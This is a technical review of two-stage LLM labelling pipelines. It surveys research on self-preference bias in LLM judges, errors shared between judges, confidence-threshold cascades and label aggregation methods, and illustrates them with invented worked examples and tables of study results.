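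The smallest models had the highest DBG scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. This is weak evidence that small models favour their own answers, because a judge that picks at random chooses its own answers about 50% of the time. If the gold win rate were 8%, random picking would produce a score of 42.

Roytburg and colleagues added the missing control. When a judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with another model's losing answer to the same question and had the judge vote again. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. When they repeated the 2024 test on one set of news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 17.8 percentage points less than other models' inferior summaries.

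Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models. On a set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 23 points more than other models' wrong answers. The overall findings also held, with more noise, when the comparison used only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer. This comparison is the most relevant to yes/no labels, because two wrong labels on the same message are always identical.

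*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal in quality. It measured how often a judge chose its own answer, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. Results ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found bias in both directions. GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher.

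The baseline in the April study doesn't remove everything it is meant to. It counts each pair of outside answers from both sides, so a judge's preference for a style such as bullet points cancels out of the baseline. If the judge's own model also writes in bullet points, the study still counts that preference as self-preference. But the measured self-preference varies widely between models, which is a good reason to test the particular judge a pipeline will use.

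### An experiment without writing style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. The selections contained none of the models' own words but still reflected their preferences. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

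Each model then scored all 300 selections three times without being told their source. It rated them from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the items depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than the rest. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than the rest.

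Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for how strict each judge was and how good each selector was. With all ten judges included, they estimated self-preference at 0.18 points after this adjustment. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections: in every category, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. Without those two judges, the estimate fell to 0.003 points.

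Since leaving out judges can distort a result, the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and let the bias differ between them. They found no significant self-preference on average, but the bias varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the category. With only ten judges, that variation makes the average uncertain by roughly 0.3 points either way. The blind test therefore can't rule out a modest average self-preference or a real bias in particular judges.

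In the second experiment, the researchers told each judge whose selection it was scoring, and half the time this was false. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored almost identically without being told the source. The prompt then labelled each one as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model".

| Average score | Attributed to the judge | Attributed to another model |
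|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The stated source of a selection moved scores by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections attributed to themselves than to those attributed to others. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the scores of "own" selections and lowered those of "other" selections. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised "own" scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered "other" scores. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but "other" scores by more.

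A follow-up with 90 research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, found a smaller effect. Telling the judge that a proposal was its own work raised the proposal's overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

These were graded scores of creative work, so they don't show how many yes/no labels an attribution would change. A shift of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale would probably change labels only in some borderline cases, which are most of what the second judge sees. A prompt can also reveal the source by accident, for instance by including the words "here is your earlier answer" or by continuing the first model's conversation.

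### What carries over to true/false verdicts

The reason given with a label has a style that a judge could recognise, unlike a bare "false". In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) studied answers made up of a multiple-choice option and a short reason, a format close to the first model's record in two-stage labelling. Judges had to pick the correct one of two such answers. Replacing two words in the judge's own reason with synonyms made it more likely to reject its own wrong answer. Mistral Small, for example, chose the other model's correct answer 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%.

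Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers had the judge's style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but self-preference increased. With no difference in style, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with. In another test, they swapped the reasons given for the two answers. The three stronger models accepted the other model's correct option more often when it came with a reason they had written.

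Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested true/false verdicts directly, though on whole answers and not on earlier labels. Twelve judges decided whether an answer met one criterion, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. The researchers calculated

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own model's failures / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

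On simple instructions, the ratio was above 1 for 11 judges, but clearly above 1 for only two of them. On software tests, it was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, so its ratio compares two kinds of fairly rare mistake.

GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and fell to zero in the easiest. But difficulty was an average over all 12 judges, so a problem that GPT-5 in particular misunderstands could still count as easy. The same misunderstanding would then lead GPT-5 both to write faulty code and to approve it on review. A stricter comparison used medical criteria that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both failed, according to a majority of five models. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.46 times as often as Sonnet's.

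Judges that use written criteria don't always favour their own answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave Claude Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher scores than its own (0.886 against 0.874), and Sonnet 5's scores for the two models differed by only 0.003.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether judges favour their own model's labels. Six open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors were accepted. For every judge, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

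That could be because the judge favours its own answers or because it misreads the question the same way again. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. A model that would still give the same wrong answer will accept it regardless of who wrote it.

There seems to be no published experiment that separates these explanations when a judge reviews yes/no labels from its own model and from other models. To find out whether their own pipeline has this problem, researchers will have to test it.

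### A test for yes/no labels

Testing whether a judge favours its own model's labels requires two models from different developers. Both models label the same messages, which people have already labelled by hand, and give reasons for their labels. Each model then reviews both sets, one label at a time, without being told which model produced the label. The researcher counts how often each judge upholds each model's labels.

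Right and wrong labels should be counted separately, because a judge with no self-preference can still uphold more of its own model's labels if more of them are right. Suppose a judge upholds 95% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones, whichever model produced them. If its own model is right 90% of the time and the other model 80%, the judge will uphold 90.5% of its own model's labels and 86% of the other's.

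The wrong labels should come from messages that both models got wrong. The judge's tendency to misread those messages then affects both sets of labels equally, and because the labels are identical, the sets differ only in their reasons. The table gives three invented results for 100 messages that both models got wrong and 100 that both got right. Model A is the first model in the pipeline.

| Invented result | Judge | A's wrong labels upheld | B's wrong labels upheld | A's right labels upheld | B's right labels upheld |
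|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | A | 60 | 45 | 97 | 94 |
| | B | 45 | 60 | 94 | 97 |
| A's reasons are more convincing | A | 60 | 45 | 97 | 94 |
| | B | 60 | 45 | 97 | 94 |
| Deference or misreading | A | 60 | 60 | 97 | 97 |
| | B | 60 | 60 | 97 | 97 |

Judge A's results are the same in the first two cases, so a researcher who tested only that judge couldn't tell those cases apart. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at finding errors in Gemini's solutions to hard maths problems. Gemini's results alone would look like self-preference, but GPT-5's results suggest that the errors in those solutions may just have been harder to find.

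One hundred messages that both models mislabelled are enough to detect a large effect. If judge A upheld its own model's wrong label but not B's on 25 messages, and B's but not its own model's on 10, the gap would be 15 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. Detecting a five-point gap would take a much larger sample. In the invented example, a fifth of the messages sent for review have wrong labels. If model B also got half of those wrong, finding 100 shared errors would mean labelling about 1,000 of the messages sent for review by hand.

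The researcher can then repeat the test, this time telling the judge the source of each label, sometimes falsely, as Chae and colleagues did. This shows whether the stated source itself changes the judge's verdicts.

### Remedies and their costs

The prompt shouldn't describe the label as the judge's own or as another model's, because either description can change the verdict. Leaving out the source takes almost no effort and removes this effect, but it doesn't stop a judge from recognising a familiar style or repeating a misreading.

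Rewriting the reason can disguise its style but requires another model call. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Mahbub and Feng's two-word swaps raised overall accuracy for six of nine judges but lowered it by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

Removing the first model's reason leaves the second judge no style to recognise, but it also removes evidence that could help with a long text. A sensible compromise is to pass on only the sentence the first model relied on, quoted exactly. The choice of sentence may still reflect the model's habits, as the story selections did, but the wording comes from the person who wrote the text.

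Using a judge from another developer deals with more of the problem, because the judge is also less likely to repeat the first model's misreading. Lu and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were more likely to pass wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to pass wrong answers from other families. A larger model from the same developer may not be different enough. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 passed faulty code from GPT-OSS-120B, a model from the same developer, about 12 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. Apart from the need for an equally capable judge, the main drawback is that private texts may have to go to a second company.

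A panel of judges reduces the effect of any one model's bias. A majority vote of five models cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2, but requires five calls per item. Zhang and colleagues warn that relying on consensus can reinforce a bias that most judges share.

Having the judge reason more is less promising. More reasoning effort didn't reduce GPT-5's self-preference on simple instructions, and Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results from step-by-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues had more success with splitting the decision into parts. Their judges compared answers on five separate qualities, which cut the bias by an average of 31.5%. For the invented question, the judge could decide separately whether the message is about a real person and whether the writer wants to know what to do, though this approach is untested for yes/no labels.

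Jin and colleagues tried something similar, turning each disputed answer into one small question about the image. The check overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the judge had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. At those rates, it helps only if fewer than about 66% of the accepted answers are right. In the invented example, 80% of the labels sent for review are already right, so the same check would overturn more right labels than wrong ones.

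The surest way to stop a second judge from favouring its own model's labels is to withhold the first label and have the judge label the text itself. It can still misread the text in the same way the first model did.

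## When both judges make the same mistake

An error survives the second stage when the second judge makes the same mistake as the first. A Boolean label has only one wrong value, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. If a question has several possible answers, two wrong judges may choose different ones, and their disagreement reveals that there is an error. Agreement on a Boolean label is strong evidence for it only if the judges tend to make mistakes on different items.

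### Counting shared errors

Two judges' errors are independent if the second judge is no more likely to be wrong on the items the first got wrong than on the rest. The comparison should only include items with the same true label. If both judges label items "yes" too readily, they will make most of their mistakes on items whose true label is "no", so pooling all the items would make their errors look related even if they were independent within each true label.

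For items with the same true label, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both judges get wrong:

shared errors = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If their errors were independent, only the first term, p₁ × p₂, would remain.

In the invented example, the first model wrongly labels "yes" 450 of the 9,000 messages whose true label is "no". Suppose the second judge labelled all 9,000 without seeing the first labels, and its repair rate was 60% and its damage rate 5%, as before. It would repeat 180 of the 450 errors and add about 428 of its own, for an error rate of 6.8%. An independent judge with the same error rate would repeat only about 30 of the 450. The correlation between the first model's errors and the second judge's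 is about 0.30.

The repair and damage rates also show the dependence between the judges, without the formula. An independent judge would be as accurate on the first model's errors as on its correct labels, so a damage rate of 5% would imply a repair rate of 95%. Dependence lowers the repair rate to 60%.

When both judges make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct. If both judges labelled all 10,000 messages at these rates, they would agree on "yes" for 940, and 180 of those labels (19%) would be wrong. If their errors were independent, only about 4% would be wrong.

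Some of this excess can arise without any shared habit, because some items are simply harder. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages whose correct label is "no" are hard, and each judge independently gets 40% of the hard ones and 1% of the others wrong. Each judge's overall error rate is then 4.9%. With ρ at zero, the formula predicts about two shared errors, but there would be about 16, nearly all on the hard messages. The reason both judges were wrong makes no difference to the finished labels, but it does affect the remedy. Replacing the second judge with an equally capable one from another developer won't help much with messages that are hard for every model.

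Faulty reference labels also inflate the count of shared errors. Suppose two judges each get 2% of 1,000 items wrong, independently, and 20 of the reference labels are wrong. On average, the judges would share less than one real error. But both would label about 19 of the 20 mislabelled items correctly, and each of those would count as a shared error. Before blaming the judges, a researcher should therefore recheck the reference labels on items where both judges disagree with them.

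### Studies across many models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the best-known evidence that models share errors, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

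That measure is useless for Boolean labels, where it would always be 100%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use one that does carry over. For yes/no labels without probabilities, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency:

expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

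Here a₁ and a₂ are the judges' accuracies. The formula looks like Cohen's kappa, but kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each labeller says yes rather than how often each is right. The two invented judges would agree on 91.4% of all messages, compared with an expected 87.2%, giving an error consistency of 0.33. This measure pools items whose correct answer is yes with those whose correct answer is no, so a shared tendency to favour one answer raises it.

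Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

Studies from 2026 find the same dependence in newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven developers on items that 100 people had each labelled. A standard formula converts the average correlation between errors into a number of independent votes:

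effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

In the dataset closest to yes/no labelling, where judges chose which of two hypotheses better explained some events, the average correlation was 0.33. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes, and by the same formula a pair would be equivalent to 1.5. Their majority vote was right 88.7% of the time, less often than the best single judge (91.2%). In another dataset, with three possible answers, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong.

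Kohli also checked whether the difficulty of the items, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explained the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap. This is good evidence that it isn't the whole explanation, although some items may be hard for models even when human annotators agree on them.

Choosing a second judge from another developer seems to help only a little. In Kohli's main dataset, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true/false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different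 families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depended on the error rates alone. A second judge from another developer can therefore fail to reduce shared errors if it is less accurate.

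Shared errors also limit the accuracy of any rule for choosing between judges. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that they all missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. No vote or cascade that picks one of their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy on that set. The two invented judges share 260 errors across all 10,000 messages, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their labels would reach only 97.4% accuracy.

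### Nine tests of a cheap first judge

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a design very similar to two-stage labelling in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Their first judges were two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These models write no text, so one might expect them to make different mistakes from language models, which reason before answering.

The researchers divided 5,003 judgments from seven public datasets into nine panels. Two panels had yes/no criteria, one for checking students' chemistry answers and the other, from the HealthBench benchmark, for checking chatbot replies to health questions. The other seven mostly used graded scales, for material such as learners' essays and chatbot conversations. Three language models from their developers' fast, cheap tiers (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged the same items with the same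 criteria.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took each decision model's most confident errors and counted how often the language models gave the same wrong answer. On the graded panels, they took the 12 most confident errors from each, 84 in all, which gave 252 verdicts from the three judges. On HealthBench, they took the six most confident false "yes" and the six most confident false "no" verdicts. They estimated what independent judges would do from how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

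| First judge | Criteria | Verdicts repeating its confident errors | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Graded | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | Graded | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |
| Jev | Yes/no (HealthBench) | 32 of 36 (88.9%) | 27.8% |
| Decider | Yes/no (HealthBench) | 16 of 36 (44.4%) | 24.8% |

The graded figures don't translate directly into yes/no terms. Jev and the language models mostly gave lower grades than the human raters, so they would often have given the same wrong grade anyway, which is why the expected rate is about half. A second judge that disagrees with a wrong yes/no label must also be right, but on a graded scale it can give a different grade and still be wrong. Of the language models' 36 verdicts on the Decider's confident essay errors, only 16 repeated the error, but all 36 were wrong, and the other 20 were even further below the human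 grade.

The same language models repeated nearly 90% of Jev's confident errors on HealthBench, so the Decider's 44.4% does not show that yes/no criteria protect against shared errors. The models repeated the Decider's error in 13 of 18 verdicts on its false "yes" answers but in 3 of 18 on its false "no" answers. Each HealthBench figure is based on only 12 errors, so the true rates could be quite different.

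The language models were most likely to repeat Jev's confident errors. On HealthBench, they repeated 55.8% of all 92 of Jev's errors, well below the rate for the confident ones. On the seven graded panels, they repeated 80% to 93% of Jev's errors with confidence of at least 0.75, but 55% to 71% of those with confidence between 0.5 and 0.75. This is a problem for two-stage labelling, because it keeps the labels on which a second judge is least likely to disagree.

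More expensive models did little better. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors on the graded panels and 79.8% of the Decider's.

The researchers also worked out how accurate a cascade would have been if it had kept a decision model's confident verdicts and taken a language model's verdict on the rest. Its advantage over the language model alone depends only on the kept items, because the two use the same verdicts everywhere else:

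cascade's accuracy − second judge's accuracy = share of items kept × (first judge's accuracy on them − second judge's accuracy on them)

On one panel of chatbot replies, Gemini corrected 16 of Jev's errors among the items sent to it and got one item wrong that Jev had right. But Jev was slightly less accurate than Gemini on the items that were not sent on, so the cascade scored 52.8%, compared with 54.3% when Gemini labelled every item.

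With the cheaper language models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. With the more expensive ones, the largest gain over the best single judge from either tier was 1.7 points. In the main test on HealthBench, a cascade from Jev to Gemini gained 2.0 points, but only Jev was right on 18 of the kept items and only Gemini on 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although the Decider had a lower repetition rate, its cascades gained nothing on HealthBench with a hindsight threshold, because the Decider was already as accurate as the best language model there.

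On seven of the nine panels, a cascade starting with Jev and designed to match the best language model cost less than half as much. Shared errors explain part of this saving, because skipping the second judge loses nothing when it would only have repeated the first judge's mistake. On pairs of answers, the Jev cascade of Li and colleagues also beat a strong single judge by 0.9 points.

### Raising the threshold

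A higher threshold sends more errors to the second judge, but it improves the labels only if that judge gets those items right. In the invented example, the first model leaves 250 errors among the 8,000 labels it keeps at a threshold of 0.80. The table shows the results if the researcher sent all 8,000 to the second judge, using three of the repetition rates above. It assumes a damage rate of 1%, which means the second judge would change about 78 of the 7,750 correct labels to wrong ones.

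| Share of kept errors repeated | Errors repaired | Errors left | Net change in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% (Jev, graded) | 10 | 240 | −68 |
| 89% (Jev, HealthBench) | 28 | 222 | −50 |
| 44% (Decider, HealthBench) | 139 | 111 | +61 |

The first row is pessimistic for yes/no labels because its rate comes from graded scales, but the second row isn't much better. An extra 8,000 reviews would help only if the damage rate were below about 0.13% with 96% repetition, or below about 1.8% with 44% repetition.

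Raising the threshold a little is less risky than sending every message to the second judge, because the second judge can probably catch errors just above the old threshold more easily than the first model's most confident errors. The researcher can measure how often the second judge repeats the first model's errors by hand-labelling a random sample of kept messages and running the second judge on them without showing it the first labels. In the invented example, 3.1% of kept labels are wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 31 errors. That is enough to distinguish a repetition rate of 96% from one of 44%, but not from one of 89%.

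### Combining labels without reference labels

Another way to use two sets of labels is to estimate statistically which label is right. The classic method, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, needs no reference labels. It starts with guessed error rates for each labeller and uses them to calculate the probability of each possible true label for every item. It then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

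The method assumes that labellers' errors are independent once the true label is known:

P(both labels | true label) = P(first label | true label) × P(second label | true label)

*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two language models, using 400 human labels as a starting point. With only two judges, the method needs some outside information of this kind. The judges' yes/no labels fall into four combinations, which give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. Without outside information, many sets of error rates would fit the labels equally well.

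Even with the right error rates, the independence assumption makes the method too sure of itself. In the invented example, the first model finds 80% of true yes messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The second judge would find 88% and wrongly flag 6.8%. If both say yes, the method calculates

odds of a true yes = (0.10 / 0.90) × (0.80 / 0.05) × (0.88 / 0.068) ≈ 23

When both judges say "yes", the method gives a probability of about 96% that the true label is yes, but this is so for only 81% of those messages. The method counts the second "yes" as fresh evidence when it is partly a repeat of the first judge's mistake. When the method must also estimate the error rates, it treats shared errors as correct labels and overestimates both judges' accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues found that, on a set of film reviews, the method's estimates of shared error were too low for most pairs of models.

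*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which assuming independence leads to near-certainty in the wrong yes/no label, even though each judge's individual error rates are correct. The paper also proves that adding more judges doesn't always solve the problem. Its proposed method models the dependence between judges directly and outperformed the classic methods on three real datasets.

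The classic method often makes little difference. In Kohli's two-answer dataset, it raised the panel's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, still below the best single judge, and in the main three-answer dataset, it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends either this method or the related method GLAD when models agree poorly or have different biases. GLAD also estimates each item's difficulty, which should account for some shared errors, but not for a misunderstanding common to all the models.

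Treating agreement as proof has the same weakness. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues paired each of 4,000 passages from financial statements with five accounting rules. Three models from different companies then judged whether the passage in each of the 20,000 pairs met the rule. People labelled the pairs on which the models disagreed, but the researchers accepted 11,161 unanimous labels without a human check. Any errors that all three models shared are still in the dataset, and nobody knows how many there are.

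Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require human labels or independent models. They give both models a claim and its opposite, in separate calls. In the invented example, the opposite could be "The writer does not ask for medical advice about a real person." If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't catch cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a clean result doesn't show that the labels are right.

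### Why judges fail together

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, since most language models are trained on much of the same public text, and some on one another's output. The Decider's published training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label artificial examples, and Luna, one of the judges in the study, is a smaller model from the same series. Kim and colleagues' finding that models from the same company make more similar errors fits this explanation. But developers disclose little about their training data, and none of these studies varied it while holding everything else constant.

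The human labels may also follow a convention missing from the written definition. Rao and Callison-Burch found an example in a yes/no criterion for chatbot replies, which asked whether a reply made good use of a given fact. For 18 replies, there was no fact. The human raters answered yes for all 18, while Jev answered no for 16 and each language model answered no for 12 or 13. Answering no is a reasonable reading of the criterion. On graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that raters marked learners' essays against other learners' work, while the models applied a stricter standard to "some errors".

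The researchers inferred these conventions after looking at the errors, so the explanation is tentative. It also fits the Decider less well. That model answered yes for 16 of the 18 replies without a fact, and under one way of scoring the essays, it agreed with the raters almost as much as they agreed with each other. Its training data included human ratings from one of the other datasets, so it may have learned the raters' habits on that dataset from examples. Nothing disclosed about its training explains the essay result.

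Ambiguous items could account for many of the apparent shared errors on graded scales. On the six graded panels with several raters per item, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation for HealthBench, where the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 confident errors and all 12 of the Decider's.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the judges' instructions to untrained people. In the invented example, someone who has read only the written definition could label the messages on which both models contradict the reference label. If that person agrees with the models, the reference labels probably follow an unwritten rule, and adding that rule to the definition could correct both models. If not, the models are probably misreading the text, and the researcher needs a better second judge or a person to review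 such messages.

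## How well the finished labels agree with people

For a two-stage pipeline, "agreement with people" can refer to four different comparisons, each of which gives a different figure in the invented example. The first three rows assume that the human labels are always right, and the last assumes that two people each independently mislabel 2% of messages.

| Comparison | Messages | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
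| First model with people | all 10,000 | 93.5% |
| Second judge with people | the 2,000 sent | 88.0% |
| Merged labels with people | all 10,000 | 95.1% |
| Two people with each other | all 10,000 | 96.1% |

The second judge labelled 88% of the sent messages correctly, compared with 80% for the first model on the same messages. The first model's overall accuracy is higher, at 93.5%, because it includes the easier messages that were kept. The second judge's 88% doesn't reflect errors in those kept messages. If the first model had left 1,000 errors among them instead of 250, the second judge would still score 88%, but the merged labels would be only 87.6% accurate.

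In *AutoRelAnnotator*, Rokon, Desai and colleagues give such a breakdown for a Walmart pipeline that grades how well products match shoppers' searches. The pipeline tries three classifiers in order of increasing size and, if none gives a high-confidence label, combines their labels by vote.

| Where the label was decided | Share of items | Agreement with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 74.5% | 91.2% |
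| Middle model | 12.5% | 86.8% |
| Largest model | 5.9% | 84.5% |
| Vote | 7.1% | 79.2% |
| Whole pipeline | 100% | 89.1% |

Checking only the items that went to a vote would underestimate the pipeline's agreement with people by ten points. The pipeline halved the computing cost of using the largest model alone, which scored 88.9%, but barely changed accuracy. The labels had five grades and came from models trained on 1.2 million examples, so the percentages don't apply to yes/no labels from a prompted model. Agreement would probably still fall on harder items with those labels.

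### A pipeline tested against GPT-6

Li and colleagues ran one of the most thorough tests of a two-stage pipeline. The first judge was the decision model Jev, and the second was GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. Most of the tests used pairs of answers, so Jev judged each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the results:

average probability of A = ½ × (probability of A when shown first + probability of A when shown second)

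The confidence score was the average probability of the winning answer. If the score was below the threshold, GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing Jev's verdict, and GPT-6's verdict was final. A yes/no question about a single text would need only one call to Jev.

To choose a threshold, the researchers ran both judges on a small labelled set and worked out how the pipeline would have done at each candidate threshold. An item scored +1 if only the pipeline was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right, and 0 otherwise. They then took the lowest threshold that kept the loss within two percentage points, using one of two rules:

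point rule: average score ≥ −0.02

lower-bound rule: average score − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

n is the number of labelled items. The method in *Trust or Escalate* limits disagreement with people, but these rules limit only how much worse the pipeline can do than the second judge. If the second judge, GPT-6, is wrong on a fifth of the items, a pipeline that is also wrong on a fifth will pass.

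The point rule is risky because a threshold can look good by luck. In one set of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which the point rule accepts. The lower bound was −4.3 points, so the lower-bound rule raised the threshold to 0.95. In a simulation with 96 labelled pairs, thresholds chosen by the point rule lost more than two points 44% of the time, compared with 5% for the lower-bound rule. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset cut this to 0.6%.

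The lower-bound rule has its own weakness, because the standard deviation and the lower bound are both zero whenever the pipeline and GPT-6 are right on exactly the same items, however few items the researcher checked. Both thresholds in the study's final test passed this way, with no differences in 100 pairs. But a pipeline that did worse than GPT-6 on 2% of pairs would show no difference in 100 pairs about 13% of the time. An exact bound would require 149 pairs without a loss to rule out a 2% loss rate at 95% confidence.

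### The results on pairs of answers

For the main test, the researchers used the point rule on 96 pairs to set a threshold of 0.9, then applied it to 1,610 others. Most came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The rest came from JudgeBench, which has harder questions on knowledge, logic, maths and code.

| Pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Pipeline | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
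|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41% |

The second judge helped far more on JudgeBench, where it raised accuracy by 11 points, but the pipeline saved much less money there.

The pipeline was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7). All of this advantage must come from the kept pairs, on which Jev was about 1.4 points more accurate according to the benchmark's labels. Faulty labels may explain part of that difference. A member of the team examined 29 RewardBench pairs on which the judges disagreed, without seeing the labels or verdicts. The final human decisions agreed with GPT-6 on 17 pairs and with Jev on five, and seven were left undecided. The safer conclusion is that the pipeline was about as accurate as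 GPT-6 at less than half the cost. In a live run on 510 of the pairs, more than half of them from JudgeBench, the pipeline scored 92.5% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same rule failed with GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge. The rule gave a threshold of 0.7, and the pipeline then did 4.8 points worse on JudgeBench than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench.

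The final test used 570 new pairs from two sets of questions on which Jev was weak. The lower-bound rule, applied to 100 other pairs from each set, gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The pipeline sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 76.1% for Jev alone. The pipeline cost only a quarter less than GPT-6 alone. In the larger set, an automatic checker had determined which answer was correct. Much of this result therefore concerns correctness rather than agreement with people.

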